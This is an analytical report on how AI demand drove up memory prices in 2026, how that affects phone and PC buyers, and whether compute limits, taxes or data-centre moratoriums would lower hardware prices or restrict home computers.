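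Graphics cards carry their own DRAM, and Burke and colleagues blame the memory makers for rising card prices too. But a card's price also depends on its processor and on demand from gamers, so the price of memory kits is a poor guide to how much more a card should cost.

By autumn, contract prices were rising more slowly. The benchmark flash chip stayed at $30.61 in October, its first month without an increase since early 2025. For the fourth quarter, the research firm TrendForce expects contract prices of ordinary DRAM to rise 10% to 15% (박, 2026, *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장*). IDC expects memory prices to rise 20% to 30%.

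### Higher prices or more memory?

Counterpoint's figures for the third quarter of 2026 show how little of the boom came from selling more memory. DRAM revenue was 369% higher than a year earlier, or 4.69 times as much, at just under $200 billion. The average price follows from a simple division:

change in average price = change in revenue ÷ change in shipments

钛媒体's *机构：三季度全球DRAM营收逼近2000亿美元，同比大增369%* (2026) reports that third-quarter DRAM revenue grew 369% over a year, while shipments grew about 4% since the previous quarter. News reports give the two figures side by side, but they cover different periods. If shipments also grew by about 4% over the year, the average price rose to 4.69 ÷ 1.04 ≈ 4.5 times its level a year earlier. If they grew by 16%, the rate at which IDC had expected supply to grow in 2026, it rose to 4.69 ÷ 1.16 ≈ 4.0 times that level.

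Higher prices account for about 97% of the growth in revenue in the first case and 90% in the second. These shares are based on logarithms because revenue is price multiplied by quantity sold.

Other figures are close to this range. IDC reports that memory costs rose about 350% in a year, also to about 4.5 times their earlier level. *Q3 2026 NAND Revenue Jumps 23% to a Record* (Choi, 2026) reports that flash memory revenue grew about 400% in a year while shipments grew 14%, so the average price rose to about 4.4 times its level a year earlier.

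The averages cover everything from phone memory to HBM, so they don't show exactly what any one buyer paid. But revenue from ordinary memory grew faster than revenue from HBM, so a shift towards expensive HBM is unlikely to explain the rise in the averages.

### Why cheap phones are disappearing

A fourfold rise in the price of memory affects cheap devices most. In the third quarter of 2025, memory made up about 20% of the cost of the parts in a low-end phone, or $20 of every $100. If memory becomes 4.5 times as expensive and nothing else changes, that $20 becomes $90 and the total rises from $100 to $170. Memory's share is then 53%, close to the 54% that Counterpoint now reports.

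A manufacturer with a thin profit margin can't absorb a 70% increase in the cost of its parts. It can charge more, fit less memory or stop making the phone. IDC expects manufacturers to sell about 180 million phones for under $200 in 2027, compared with 533 million in 2025. Its previous forecast was 285 million. IDC also thinks phones under $100, of which about 171 million were sold in 2025, will never be profitable to make again.

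The loss of cheap models also raises the average price of a phone, even if the remaining models' prices stay the same, as 凤凰网's *14年来首次！2027年全球手机出货量跌破10亿部* (2026) points out. IDC's figures imply that 1.27 billion phones sold for an average of $455 in 2025. If those under $200 averaged $130, the rest would have averaged about $690. If both averages stayed the same but sales changed as IDC expects, the overall average would still rise to about $585 in 2027.

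On that assumption, the loss of cheap phones accounts for more than half of the forecast rise to $682. The remaining increase is about 17%, within the 10% to 30% price rise that IDC expects from the major brands. This split is imprecise, because a phone that goes from $190 to $220 counts as a lost cheap phone even though its buyer just sees a higher price. But the 50% rise in the average still overstates the increase on a typical model.

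Some cost increases lead to lower specifications instead of higher prices. IDC expected a phone that once came with 12 GB of memory and 256 GB of storage to have 8 GB and 128 GB at the same price, or worse. PC makers can also reduce specifications.

IDC expects PC prices to rise 15.7% in 2027 (Gangwar, 2026, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*). It expects PC shipments to fall 13.9% in 2026, to 255 million, and another 11.2% in 2027, to 227 million, which would be the lowest total since 2005. In early December some shops were still selling laptops with 16 gigabytes of memory for under $500, and IDC advised people who needed a new phone or laptop to buy it soon.

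### Who pays most

People on low incomes lose the most, because they buy the devices in which memory is the largest part of the cost. IDC expected many of them to keep their old phones longer or buy used ones. In some poorer countries, people may go back to basic phones without apps, which would reverse part of the past decade's spread of internet access.

Phones under $150 make up nearly 60% of the market in Africa and about 30% in India. In February IDC expected phone shipments to fall 20.6% in the Middle East and Africa in 2026, compared with 10.5% in China and 12.9% worldwide. IDC now expects China's shipments to fall 16.2% in 2027, to 213 million. Phone sales there were already down 22% during the November shopping festival.

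Buyers of expensive phones are better protected from rising memory prices. Memory made up a smaller share of the cost of these phones, at 10% to 15% for a flagship in 2025, and companies such as Apple and Samsung can secure supplies one or two years ahead. Customers in richer countries can also pay in monthly instalments. IDC expects iPhone shipments to fall by 2.8% in 2027 and shipments of Android phones, which include most cheap models, to fall by 15.8%.

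Gamers who build their own PCs are vulnerable to price rises because they buy memory at retail prices and have no supply contracts. Small local PC brands have a similar problem. AI developers pay more for hardware too, but their revenue is growing fast enough for them to keep buying.

### How much of this is due to AI?

Several other causes have made the shortage worse. One is that memory makers invested too little after the post-pandemic slump, which left them with little spare capacity when AI demand rose, according to ICTbusiness' *Memory Costs Will Reduce PC and Smartphone Shipments in 2026*. This helps explain why the increase in demand raised prices so much. But the industry had the same factories in mid-2025, when memory cost about a quarter as much, so underinvestment alone can't account for the increase.

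Memory has only three large manufacturers, so each has less to fear from a rival that expands and undercuts it. Burke and colleagues accuse them of using long contracts to end the cycle in which high prices lead to overproduction and then to cheap memory. Samsung has told investors that it hopes the contracts will make its business more stable, which gives the accusation some support. Its record profits are weaker evidence, because a genuine shortage would have produced them too. Even if the manufacturers are limiting supply, they could charge these prices only because buyers were willing to pay them.

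Long contracts leave less memory for everyone else, but they also cap prices for about half of what customers buy, which TrendForce gives as one reason why price increases should slow in the fourth quarter. The contracts mainly affect who pays the higher prices, since customers who have them get some protection and the others compete for the remaining memory. Large cloud companies have also ordered server memory beyond their contracts, so consumer brands have to compete with them for it too.

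Stockpiling probably explains some of the timing. IDC's *PC Market Woes Continue* (2026) reports that PC makers and shops bought early in 2026 to avoid later price rises, then spent the third quarter selling what they had. The 20.1% fall in PC shipments therefore overstates how much people had cut back that quarter. TechSpot's *PC shipments are headed for their lowest level since 2005* (2026) reports that some data-centre operators have also stockpiled, securing chips before they have the power to run them. If so, part of today's AI demand is for hardware that nobody can use yet, and that demand could fall quickly if those companies lost confidence.

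Tariffs are a much smaller cause. After the Supreme Court struck down many of President Trump's import tariffs in February 2026, his administration moved to impose a 10% tariff on all imports and planned to raise it to 15%. Such a tariff raises device prices for Americans, but it can't explain why memory costs four times as much worldwide. Phone processors and other small components have also become more expensive, which adds to the cost of phones separately from memory.

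AI demand is therefore the main cause of the price rise, and IDC's analysts agree. Past underinvestment and the small number of suppliers made prices more sensitive to that demand. It is harder to say what memory would cost today without AI, because prices were already recovering from the slump and would probably have risen somewhat anyway.

### When suppliers and analysts expect relief

Hardly anyone in the industry expects memory to become cheaper in 2027. Samsung's chief financial officer said in the summer of 2026 that shortages would probably deepen in 2027 and last through 2028 (Asharq Al-Awsat, *AI Keeps Consumer Prices High in 'RAMaggedon' Chip Crunch*, 2026). Microsoft expects the cost of console memory and storage to double again by the autumn of 2027. TrendForce thinks DRAM prices will rise faster in the first quarter of 2027. The chairman of Transcend, which makes memory products,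 expects prices to level off but thinks they are unlikely to fall.

Samsung benefits if customers believe memory will stay scarce, since that encourages them to sign long contracts. But IDC and Counterpoint, which don't sell memory, give similar dates. IDC expects meaningful relief no earlier than the second half of 2028, when new factories open, and some industry sources think the shortage could last until 2029 or 2030.

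Chinese manufacturers might ease the shortage sooner. CXMT, which sells mostly ordinary memory, increased its share of DRAM revenue by six percentage points in a year, to 10% in the second quarter of 2026. But its share fell to 9% in the third quarter, and opposition from the US government could keep its products out of some markets. IDC doubted in February that smaller Chinese suppliers could make up much of the shortage.

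New factories may not help consumers straight away, because IDC expects AI and server customers to get much of the extra memory first. It forecasts that shipments will grow again in 2028, by 3.1% for phones and 4% for PCs. But it expects the average phone to cost $685 that year, slightly more than in 2027. Its analysts don't expect memory to return to 2025 prices even after the shortage ends.

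## Would limiting frontier training make consumer hardware cheaper?

A cap on final training runs would probably lower the price of a phone or PC only slightly. Those runs account for perhaps 2–4% of demand for memory, and developers would use most of the chips for other work. A limit on all frontier research could lower prices more, especially if it slowed the growth of the whole AI industry. Hardware buyers would gain most from a tax on all AI compute or a halt to new data centres, but either would also make ordinary uses of AI scarcer or more expensive.

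### How much memory frontier training uses

A rough estimate multiplies four shares:

memory affected = AI's share of memory × frontier developers' share of AI compute × research share of their compute × final runs' share of research compute

The last factor doesn't apply to a cap on all research compute. The calculation assumes that memory use is proportional to compute use, so a developer with a tenth of the world's AI compute accounts for a tenth of the memory used for AI.

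AI's share of memory is about half, based on the IDC estimate in Gangwar's report that supply agreements and committed AI orders take up that much of the available capacity. Half may be too high, because some of those agreements could be with phone makers or other customers outside AI, but it could also soon be too low. Sohail (2026), in *AI Could Wipe Out Budget Smartphones In 2027*, reports a warning that AI hardware will take more than 60% of DRAM supply in 2027.

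For the next factor, Epoch AI has estimated how much compute five leading frontier developers were using at the end of 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Share of the world's working AI compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11–15% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10–13% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7–10% |
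| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6–8% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4–5% |

The shares in the last column depend on how many of the world's chips were running. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by then, but new chips take time to install. Assuming a three-month delay, Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million were running and that the five developers used 38% of them. Assuming a six-month delay, about 12 million were running and the developers used 51%. Google and Meta together own around a third of the world's AI compute, but much of it is used for cloud customers or for selecting what people see on social media.

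The table below shows a rough upper bound, followed by the same calculation with the newer figures. The 65% research share in the first column is close to Anthropic's in the first half of 2026, and the 50% in the second is OpenAI's in 2025. The range for final runs covers OpenAI at the low end and MiniMax at the high end.

| | Rough upper bound | Newer figures |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of memory capacity | 50% | 50% |
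| Frontier developers' share of AI compute | 50% | 38–51% |
| Research share of their compute | 65% | 50% |
| **Memory affected by a cap on all research** | **16%** | **10–13%** |
| Final runs' share of research compute | 10–25% | 10–25% |
| **Memory affected by a cap on final runs** | **2–4%** | **1–3%** |

If AI does take 60% of memory in 2027, the upper bounds rise to about 20% for all research and 5% for final runs.

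The estimate could also be too low because it uses shares of installed chips, whereas memory demand comes from new ones. OpenAI and Anthropic had about 18% of the larger working total. If they quadruple their compute in a year while the world's triples, they take about 28% of the new capacity. If all five developers were growing that fast, frontier research could account for 24% of memory demand instead of 16%.

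Assuming that every operation needs the same amount of memory creates an error in the other direction. Serving customers probably takes more memory per operation than pre-training does, because AI agents rely on ordinary DRAM. If so, the figures for final runs are too high.

### From memory demand to prices

The effect on prices depends on how strongly buyers and manufacturers respond to them. The demand elasticity measures the buyers' response, and the supply elasticity is the percentage by which output rises when the price rises by 1%. For small changes:

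percentage fall in price ≈ percentage fall in demand ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

When some demand disappears, the price falls until other buyers take more memory or manufacturers make less. If neither group responds much, the price has to fall a long way.

The past year gives a crude idea of how weak these responses are. Memory prices rose to between 4 and 4.5 times their earlier level, while shipments grew by between 4% and 16%. Even if higher prices caused all of that growth, the supply elasticity was only 0.03 to 0.1. IDC expects phone shipments to fall 14% in 2026, which implies a demand elasticity of about 0.1 if phones contain as much memory as before, or nearly 0.4 if makers also put a third less memory in each phone.

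Other things also changed during the year, so these figures give only a rough basis for assuming a combined elasticity of between 0.1 and 0.5 in the short run. The elasticity should be higher over several years, because manufacturers have time to build factories or cancel planned ones. The table covers both cases. The simple formula exaggerates large changes, so the table uses the constant-elasticity version, which multiplies the old price by (1 − fall in demand)^(1 ÷ combined elasticity).

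| Combined elasticity (assumed) | Demand falls 2% | Demand falls 4% | Demand falls 16% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −10% | −18% | −58% |
| 0.5 | −4% | −8% | −29% |
| 1 | −2% | −4% | −16% |
| 2 | −1% | −2% | −8% |

In a tight market, a small cut in demand lowers the price by a larger percentage. At a combined elasticity of 0.2, removing 1% of demand lowers the price by about 5%.

Still, memory would remain expensive. A 64-gigabyte memory kit cost at least $1,300 in September 2026. If shop prices followed the price of memory, an 8% fall would save the buyer about $100. A 29% fall would bring the kit down to about $920, nearly four times what it cost a year earlier. On a cheap phone with $170 of parts, including $90 of memory, the same falls would save the manufacturer $7 or $26.

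These falls are also relative to what memory would otherwise have cost. Contract prices are still rising, so a buyer might see an 8% reduction only as a smaller price increase.

### Where the freed chips would go

All of this assumes that developers respond to a limit by buying fewer chips. They could instead use the same chips for experiments if the limit applied to final runs, or to serve more customers if it applied to research. The AI Futures Project's plan would reserve 70% of a company's compute for serving customers.

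A freed chip lowers demand for memory only if it replaces one that somebody would otherwise have bought. When compute is already scarce, much of the freed capacity goes to customers who would otherwise have gone without. If three-quarters of the chips freed by a complete halt to frontier research went to such customers, memory demand would fall by 4%, instead of the 16% expected if every freed chip replaced a purchase.

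A recent deal shows how easily one AI company can rent another's computing capacity. By May 2026 Anthropic had agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic would pay up to $15 billion a year, possibly well above the usual price. A worldwide limit would stop Anthropic from using such chips for the restricted work, but not from using them to run Claude for customers.

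Demand for that kind of work has been growing very fast. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing power grew 2.6-fold. Chip rental prices still rose about 30% in early 2026, which suggests that customers would take up much of any computing power freed from research.

If developers shift compute from research to serving customers anyway, a limit on research will affect less and less memory. At OpenAI, research fell from nearly three-quarters of compute spending in 2024 to about half of compute in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft's use of OpenAI's models in its own products could add about 25% to OpenAI's total compute, which would reduce the research share to 40%. But research took most of Anthropic's compute in early 2026, so there is no clear trend across the industry.

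Limiting the share of compute that a company may use to make models more capable could even increase demand for chips. If the limit is 5%, each extra chip for that purpose requires nineteen more for customers and safety research. A wealthy company that strongly wants to do more research would have a reason to buy all twenty.

A strict pause would avoid that problem by leaving unsold compute idle, but phone makers can't use the memory already built into idle chips. Prices would fall only once the companies, or the cloud providers they rent from, ordered less new hardware.

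### Contracts and factories

Even then, long-term contracts could delay any drop in prices. A cloud company that no longer needed all the memory it had agreed to buy would free some for other buyers if its contract let it cancel or resell. If it had to take delivery, it might store the memory or install it somewhere less useful.

AI and server customers could buy the memory freed by limiting frontier training before phone makers do, as with new capacity. Consumers would still benefit indirectly if those customers then stopped bidding for other memory.

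A government limit on manufacturers' fastest-growing market would also give them a reason to invest less. If they expected a cap to reduce demand in 2029 by 4% and planned 4% less capacity for that year, memory would cost about as much as it would have without the cap. The best chance of lower prices is therefore in the first year or two, before manufacturers have had time to change what they build. Most factories due to open in 2028 are probably too far along to cancel cheaply.

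### Slower progress could matter more

Growth in the rest of the AI industry could quickly cancel out the direct effect of a limit. The largest cloud companies have been increasing their capital spending by about 70% a year. If AI's demand for memory grew at that rate, growth in the uses a limit didn't cover would offset a 4% cut in total memory demand in about two months and a 16% cut in about nine months.

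But a limit might slow that growth. Better models bring in customers, whose money pays for more chips. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, during a surge in demand for models that write software and carry out long tasks. If new models improved more slowly, revenue would probably grow more slowly, and investors would have less reason to pay for data centres years in advance.

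This indirect effect could be larger than the direct one. Suppose AI accounts for half of memory demand today and, at constant prices, its demand would grow 70% a year while all other demand stayed flat. If slower progress reduced that growth to 40%, total demand after two years would be 24% lower than at 70% growth. In the rough estimate above, a complete halt to frontier research would remove at most about 16%.

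Nobody knows whether a limit would slow demand that much. Many businesses have barely begun to use existing models, and a freeze on new ones wouldn't stop them from expanding that use. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* adds in a footnote that the industry is already so short of compute that demand might stay above supply even under a long research cap.

Memory forecasts give the more hopeful view some support. The Japanese technology blog すまほん!! reports in *メモリ価格高騰、2027年後半以降終了か？* (2026) that TrendForce expects contract prices for every kind of DRAM to start falling in the first quarter of 2028. TrendForce thinks rising supply will ease the shortage if server shipments grow more slowly. A limit that slowed orders for AI servers could therefore make prices fall sooner. Hunt's *Think PC prices are bad now?* (2026) reports that analysts don't expect PC sales to rebound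 even if the AI boom slows. PC prices could still fall without a recovery in sales.

### Broader limits and their cost

A tax on all AI compute would reduce memory demand more reliably, since developers couldn't avoid it by moving chips from research to customers. If the elasticity of demand for compute is 0.5, a worldwide tax of 100% would cut compute purchases by 29% and memory demand by about 15%, almost as much as ending frontier research would. The same tax on frontier research alone would cut memory demand by only about 5%, even if none of the freed chips were used for anything else.

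Most of the extra relief would come at the expense of compute users outside frontier research. They would pay most of a general tax on AI compute, because frontier research uses at most about a third of it. Someone who saved $30 on a phone might pay more for the AI services on it.

A worldwide data-centre moratorium could have an even larger effect. Operators would keep replacing old chips in existing buildings, so some of AI's demand for memory would remain. If the moratorium removed half of AI's demand, total memory demand would fall by 25%, and the price would fall by 44% at a combined elasticity of 0.5. A moratorium in the United States alone would lower prices less, because companies could build elsewhere.

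Calero says a moratorium would also hold back specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes and poses little risk. A moratorium would slow the spread of weaker AI too, and that spread gives institutions a chance to adapt before stronger systems arrive.

A moratorium might also do little to slow frontier training at first. The five developers in the table use at most about half of the world's working AI compute, so they could at least double their supply by outbidding everyone else for existing capacity. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute keeps growing a third faster than the world total, their combined share will double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. A moratorium would intensify the competition for compute, and smaller companies and universities would probably lose. The limit would fully constrain frontier training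 only after the leading developers had taken most of the compute that other users have.

### Who wants a moratorium, and why?

The sponsors of the main federal proposal present it as a way to slow AI. When Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced their bill in March 2026, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders described it as a pause in AI development "to ensure the safety of humanity". The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* would stop construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law to protect the public from the dangers of AI. The House version, introduced in June, also covers expansions of existing sites, according to *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, 2026).

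The bill applies to AI facilities above 20 megawatts (Oladimeji, 2026, *Ocasio-Cortez, Sanders unveil AI Data Center Moratorium Act*). A 20-megawatt facility would have about 18,000 H100-equivalents if it used as much power per unit of computing as OpenAI's data centres. Before building could resume, Congress would have to prevent job losses, share the economic gains, protect households from higher utility bills and give communities the power to approve projects.

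The bill would also restrict exports of AI computing hardware to countries without similar protections, according to the trade publication Converge Digest. That would make it harder to move the same data centres abroad, which would increase the bill's effect on memory demand. But Daly, reporting for the Associated Press in March, thought the bill was unlikely to advance in either chamber.

States have acted mostly for other reasons. In July, New York became the first to impose a statewide moratorium on data centres, according to ABC News' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026). It lasts up to a year and is meant to protect the environment and the electricity grid. It covers new data centres that need more than 50 megawatts, enough to power about 46,000 H100-equivalents. Fourteen state legislatures have introduced restrictions, according to Data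 Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026). Maine's legislature approved a moratorium earlier in the year, but the governor vetoed it.

Voters have been even more willing to restrict construction. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, 21 of them in Ohio and seven in Illinois. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, reports that the side favouring restrictions won all but one. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects. Four Ohio communities banned data centres above 25 megawatts and at least five banned them outright. One Wisconsin community will require voter approval for any development costing more than $450 million.

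Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, counts thirteen states with such votes but reports much the same result. The governors-elect of Texas, Georgia and Maine have also called for pauses, so more statewide moratoriums may follow.

Trapnell reports that local opponents worry about water, electricity, land, noise and strain on the grid. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) describes anger over utility costs and pollution. These reports don't mention the price of phones and PCs or catastrophic risks from AI. A town can meet most of its own concerns by sending a data centre elsewhere, but that doesn't lower memory prices, because the data centre needs just as many chips wherever it is built.

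Statewide bans are harder to avoid. When New York acted, projects waiting for grid connections in the state needed more than 12 gigawatts in total, over six times the capacity of all OpenAI's data centres at the end of 2025. Some of those projects weren't data centres, and developers might never have built some of the others. But if enough large states followed New York, companies could run short of sites with power and would have to order fewer chips or build abroad.

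## Would compute limits restrict the computers people own?

None of the current proposals would restrict an ordinary PC, phone or games console. The strictest ones would affect people and organisations that keep a few servers of AI chips, or a few dozen top gaming cards, in one place. Better training methods could later lead governments to lower the limit, perhaps to a single card.

### Gaming cards and AI chips compared

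The table compares an H100 with the RTX 5090, Nvidia's flagship 2025 gaming card, and with Apple's 2025 Mac Studio, a desktop with unusually large memory.

| | RTX 5090 | Mac Studio, largest version | H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak 16-bit speed, trillion FLOP/s | 210 or 419 | roughly 30 (outside estimate) | 989 |
| Memory | 32 GB | 512 GB | 80 GB |
| Link to other chips, both directions | about 128 GB/s, through the PC | about 20 GB/s per cable | 900 GB/s, direct |

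NVIDIA gives two speeds for the gaming card, so an H100 has between 2.4 and 4.7 times its raw speed. The 4.7 figure uses the lower speed, which applies when the card keeps its running totals in 32-bit numbers, as training usually requires. The H100 has a larger advantage in how fast it exchanges data with other cards. Puget Systems' *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 32GB* lists no direct connection between cards, so data has to travel through the rest of the PC. This slows training on many cards at once, because they must constantly exchange results.

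Scher and colleagues propose a threshold of 16 H100s, which applies to both memory and computing capacity. They measure capacity by total processing performance, as the US export rules do. An H100 scores 15,824 and an RTX 5090 gaming card scores about 6,700 at its faster speed, so 38 of the gaming cards would cross the computing threshold. At the card's slower training speed, it would take 76. Forty cards match the memory of 16 H100s. Miotti and colleagues and Aguirre propose licensing rules that would start much higher, at roughly 240 and 2,400 cards respectively, even at the faster speed.

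A gaming PC with one card is far below all of these limits. Reaching the 16-H100 limit would take 38 cards, which would draw about 22 kilowatts, as much as fifteen electric heaters. But at the 2025 launch price, those cards would have cost only about $76,000, compared with $500,000 for 16 H100s, so reaching the limit takes less money than the price of H100s suggests.

The memory rule could also cover machines that people wouldn't expect it to. Three of the largest Mac Studios have more memory than 16 H100s, though matching the H100s' speed would take more than 500 Mac Studios. Chips in the same building count together, so an animation studio or a games café with 38 top graphics cards might need monitoring. The draft's definition of an AI chip may include hardware that people can repurpose for AI, and the draft leaves the details to an annex. Negotiators could exempt such cases, but they would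 have to do so explicitly.

### Who would lose something?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, prefer to limit individuals to about eight unmonitored H100s. In the online material for their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they concede that "something would be lost" under this limit. They think a limit that is too low would hamper a few people's interesting projects, while one that is too high could end in human extinction. This is a reason to err on the low side, but it doesn't show how low the limit should be, since the same reasoning would support four chips or one.

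Few individuals own nine H100s, which would cost at least $270,000. Universities, small laboratories and start-ups are more likely to own that many. Scher and colleagues give three servers with eight H100s each as an example of a cluster that would need monitoring. The owner would have to declare the chips, accept inspections and get approval before moving them. Officials might also move a small cluster into a larger data centre and let the owner use it remotely. Scher and colleagues don't consider this very burdensome, because many people already rent computing that way.

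Their training rules could be a heavier burden for academics. A run above 10^22 FLOP, which costs about $14,000 at the prices used earlier, would need written approval from both American and Chinese on-site inspectors. The laboratory would have to hand over its code, give officials access to its data, and use only methods on an approved list. A researcher with a new training method would therefore have to test it in smaller runs. Costly computing has already marginalised academics and smaller companies, according to Bornstein and Bedi, and these rules would add to that disadvantage.

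The rules would affect hobbyists mainly through the second-hand market, because some build powerful home computers from old server parts. Under the draft agreement, surplus and broken chips from monitored clusters would still count as working chips until officials certified their destruction, and nobody could resell their components without permission. Governments would also make reasonable efforts to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent, a threshold that three RTX 5090s would exceed.

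### How the line could reach a single card

Scher and colleagues already mention lowering the threshold to eight H100-equivalents, or 19 gaming cards. In an emergency, the head of the agreement's technical body could change the threshold immediately for 30 days.

Compute limits may have to tighten over time as training methods improve. If better methods cut the compute needed by a factor of three each year, a the maximum permitted cluster would have to shrink from 16 H100-equivalents to about five after one year and fewer than two after two years. An RTX 5090 counts as 0.42 of an H100, so a single card would exceed the limit after about three years and four months.

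A card over the line still couldn't train a dangerous model by itself. Suppose such a model takes 10^26 FLOP to train today. One RTX 5090, running for a year at 40% of its slower speed, performs about 2.6 × 10^21 FLOP. If better methods cut the compute needed threefold a year, closing that gap would take nearly ten years, or four and a half if they cut it tenfold a year. Barnett thinks compute-based rules would probably fail once the gap closes. Faster cards would shorten the wait, but the card's small memory might lengthen it.

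Scher and colleagues don't want to get that far. They doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers at all, and consider it "certainly not morally desirable" to try. This is one reason they would restrict AI research. If new methods stopped appearing, officials could leave the hardware limit where it was. Supporters of a long halt may therefore have to choose between restricting research and restricting the computers people can own.

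Enforcing a much lower limit would also be intrusive. A site with a hundred H100s uses about as much power as a mid-sized business, and Koopmanschap and Barten point out that there are millions of electricity customers like that. A few gaming cards would be even harder to detect, so enforcement might depend on informants and searches. Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis excludes consumer graphics cards, but they warn that better hardware and methods for training over slow connections could eventually move restricted work onto them.

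### Renting instead of owning

Barnett would prepare for future limits by restricting direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and encouraging them to rent computing over the internet instead. The chips would stay in a few large data centres, where governments could find them. He doesn't suggest taking gaming cards away from anyone.

Occasional users already pay less to rent an H100 than to buy one. At $2 an hour, the $30,000 purchase price would cover 15,000 hours of rental, which would last almost 29 years at ten hours a week. A laboratory that rented one day and night would spend the same amount in about 20 months and would not own the chip afterwards.

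Renting also makes users depend on a provider, which can raise prices or close their accounts. When rental prices jumped in early 2026, a laboratory that already owned its chips could keep working at the old cost. Restricting sales would strengthen the large cloud companies, because their smaller customers could no longer threaten to buy their own hardware.

Privacy is harder to protect on someone else's machine. Several proposals would make cloud companies check their customers' identities, and inspectors might need to know what each chip was doing. Barnett also suggests that internet providers could look for data transfer patterns that indicate training spread across many small sites. Monitoring tools might eventually verify that a job was permitted without revealing its contents, but they aren't yet reliable enough to withstand attacks by governments.

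People who run open-weight models at home avoid much of this exposure without needing a restricted cluster. According to Medallurgy's *The Inference Shift*, a $5,600 Mac Studio can run the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3. *Maximizing American Gross Domestic Intelligence with Hybrid Inference* (2025), from Stanford's Hazy Research, argues that the United States should make more use of such local computing, since millions of laptops contain AI processors that sit idle for most of the day.

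Scher and colleagues would let people keep using existing open models, partly because nobody could take them back, but home users would lose access to better ones. If a developer released a catastrophically dangerous model that could run on a small cluster, the pressure to control private hardware would come much sooner.

### Two attempts to separate gaming from other uses

Nvidia has tried to stop people from using its gaming cards to mine cryptocurrency. In February 2021, during an earlier shortage, it released the RTX 3060 with a limiter that detected Ethereum mining and roughly halved the card's mining speed. Games ran normally, and Nvidia sold separate cards to miners.

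The limiter didn't affect gamers, but it delayed determined miners by little more than a year. In March 2021 Nvidia accidentally published a driver that disabled it in some setups. That May the company added a new version to several other cards, but miners gradually recovered the lost speed, and in May 2022 the mining company NiceHash released software that restored all of it.

A limiter on AI training would be harder to design because games now use AI too. According to NVIDIA, one of the RTX 5090's lighting features trains tiny neural networks while someone plays. Blocking all neural-network training would break that feature, but a limiter that allowed small networks would have to recognise when many cards were working together on a large one.

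The US government took a different approach in its October 2023 export rules, which based licence requirements for sales to China partly on a card's performance. Gaming cards that scored below 4,800 on the measure Scher and colleagues use were exempt, but some data-centre chips below that score still needed a licence. The RTX 4090, then Nvidia's best gaming card, scored about 5,285 and fell under the rules.

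Within months Nvidia released a slower version for China, the RTX 4090 D, with 11% fewer processing cores. Nvidia said it was about 5% slower in demanding games. Chinese gamers lost little, but so did anyone buying cards for AI, since nine of the new cards had about as many cores as eight of the old ones. The rule was easier to apply than a limiter because officials needed only a specification sheet. But it blocked fast cards and allowed slightly slower ones, whether buyers wanted them for gaming or AI.

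### Can governments regulate AI chips and leave home computers alone?

The writer Scott Alexander thinks governments can limit compute without monitoring everyone who owns a computer. In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, he defends Plan A, the US–Chinese agreement proposed in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. Plan A would require chip factories, large buyers and data centres to register and accept inspections. He compares this to American rules on addictive medicines, which burden manufacturers and pharmacies without putting the whole population under surveillance. He guesses that Plan A would raise the price of AI chips by a few percent.

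He argues that ordinary computers are poor substitutes for AI chips because their memory and connections are too slow. The largest training run so far to use chips in scattered locations reached about 0.1% of frontier scale, and it used AI chips. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers, which nobody could assemble secretly.

This argument is good for phones and laptops but weaker for top gaming cards. NVIDIA (2025) described its newest gaming and data-centre chips as having the "same architecture". A few dozen such cards are also much easier to hide than a twentieth of the world's computers, though the cards could train only a small model with today's methods.

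Plan A allows for limits on consumer hardware later. Governments might step in if production were heading for about twice its current level, which Alexander expects in the mid-2030s at present growth rates. They might cap production with tradable permits or have manufacturers redesign the chips so that they couldn't train AI. He accepts that this could mean a temporary tax on home computers. He also considers Plan A's ban on training new open-weight models, which would begin after 2030, a real loss of freedom.

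Several readers replied that the redesign wouldn't work. Graphics and AI both depend on multiplying large grids of numbers, so making a chip worse at AI will often make it worse at graphics too. A chip that allowed these calculations only for approved purposes would have to monitor its owner. One reader added that manufacturers would design chips to fall just below any legal limit. Those chips would become the cheapest legal way to train AI, and regulators would have to widen the rules to include them. The RTX 4090 D is an example of a chip designed to fall just below a legal limit.

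Other readers answered that a compute limit can work without being perfect. AI chips are much cheaper to train on than gaming cards, so restricting them would still make large runs slower and more expensive, and regulators could leave a wide margin between the limit and the dangerous level above it. That would protect home computers for as long as the margin lasted. One critic would accept limits only if they always stayed above what someone could run at home, so the limit would have to rise as home computers improved. But if better methods keep reducing the compute needed for a dangerous model, the limit has to fall to stay effective, and eventually it can't also stay above what home computers can run.
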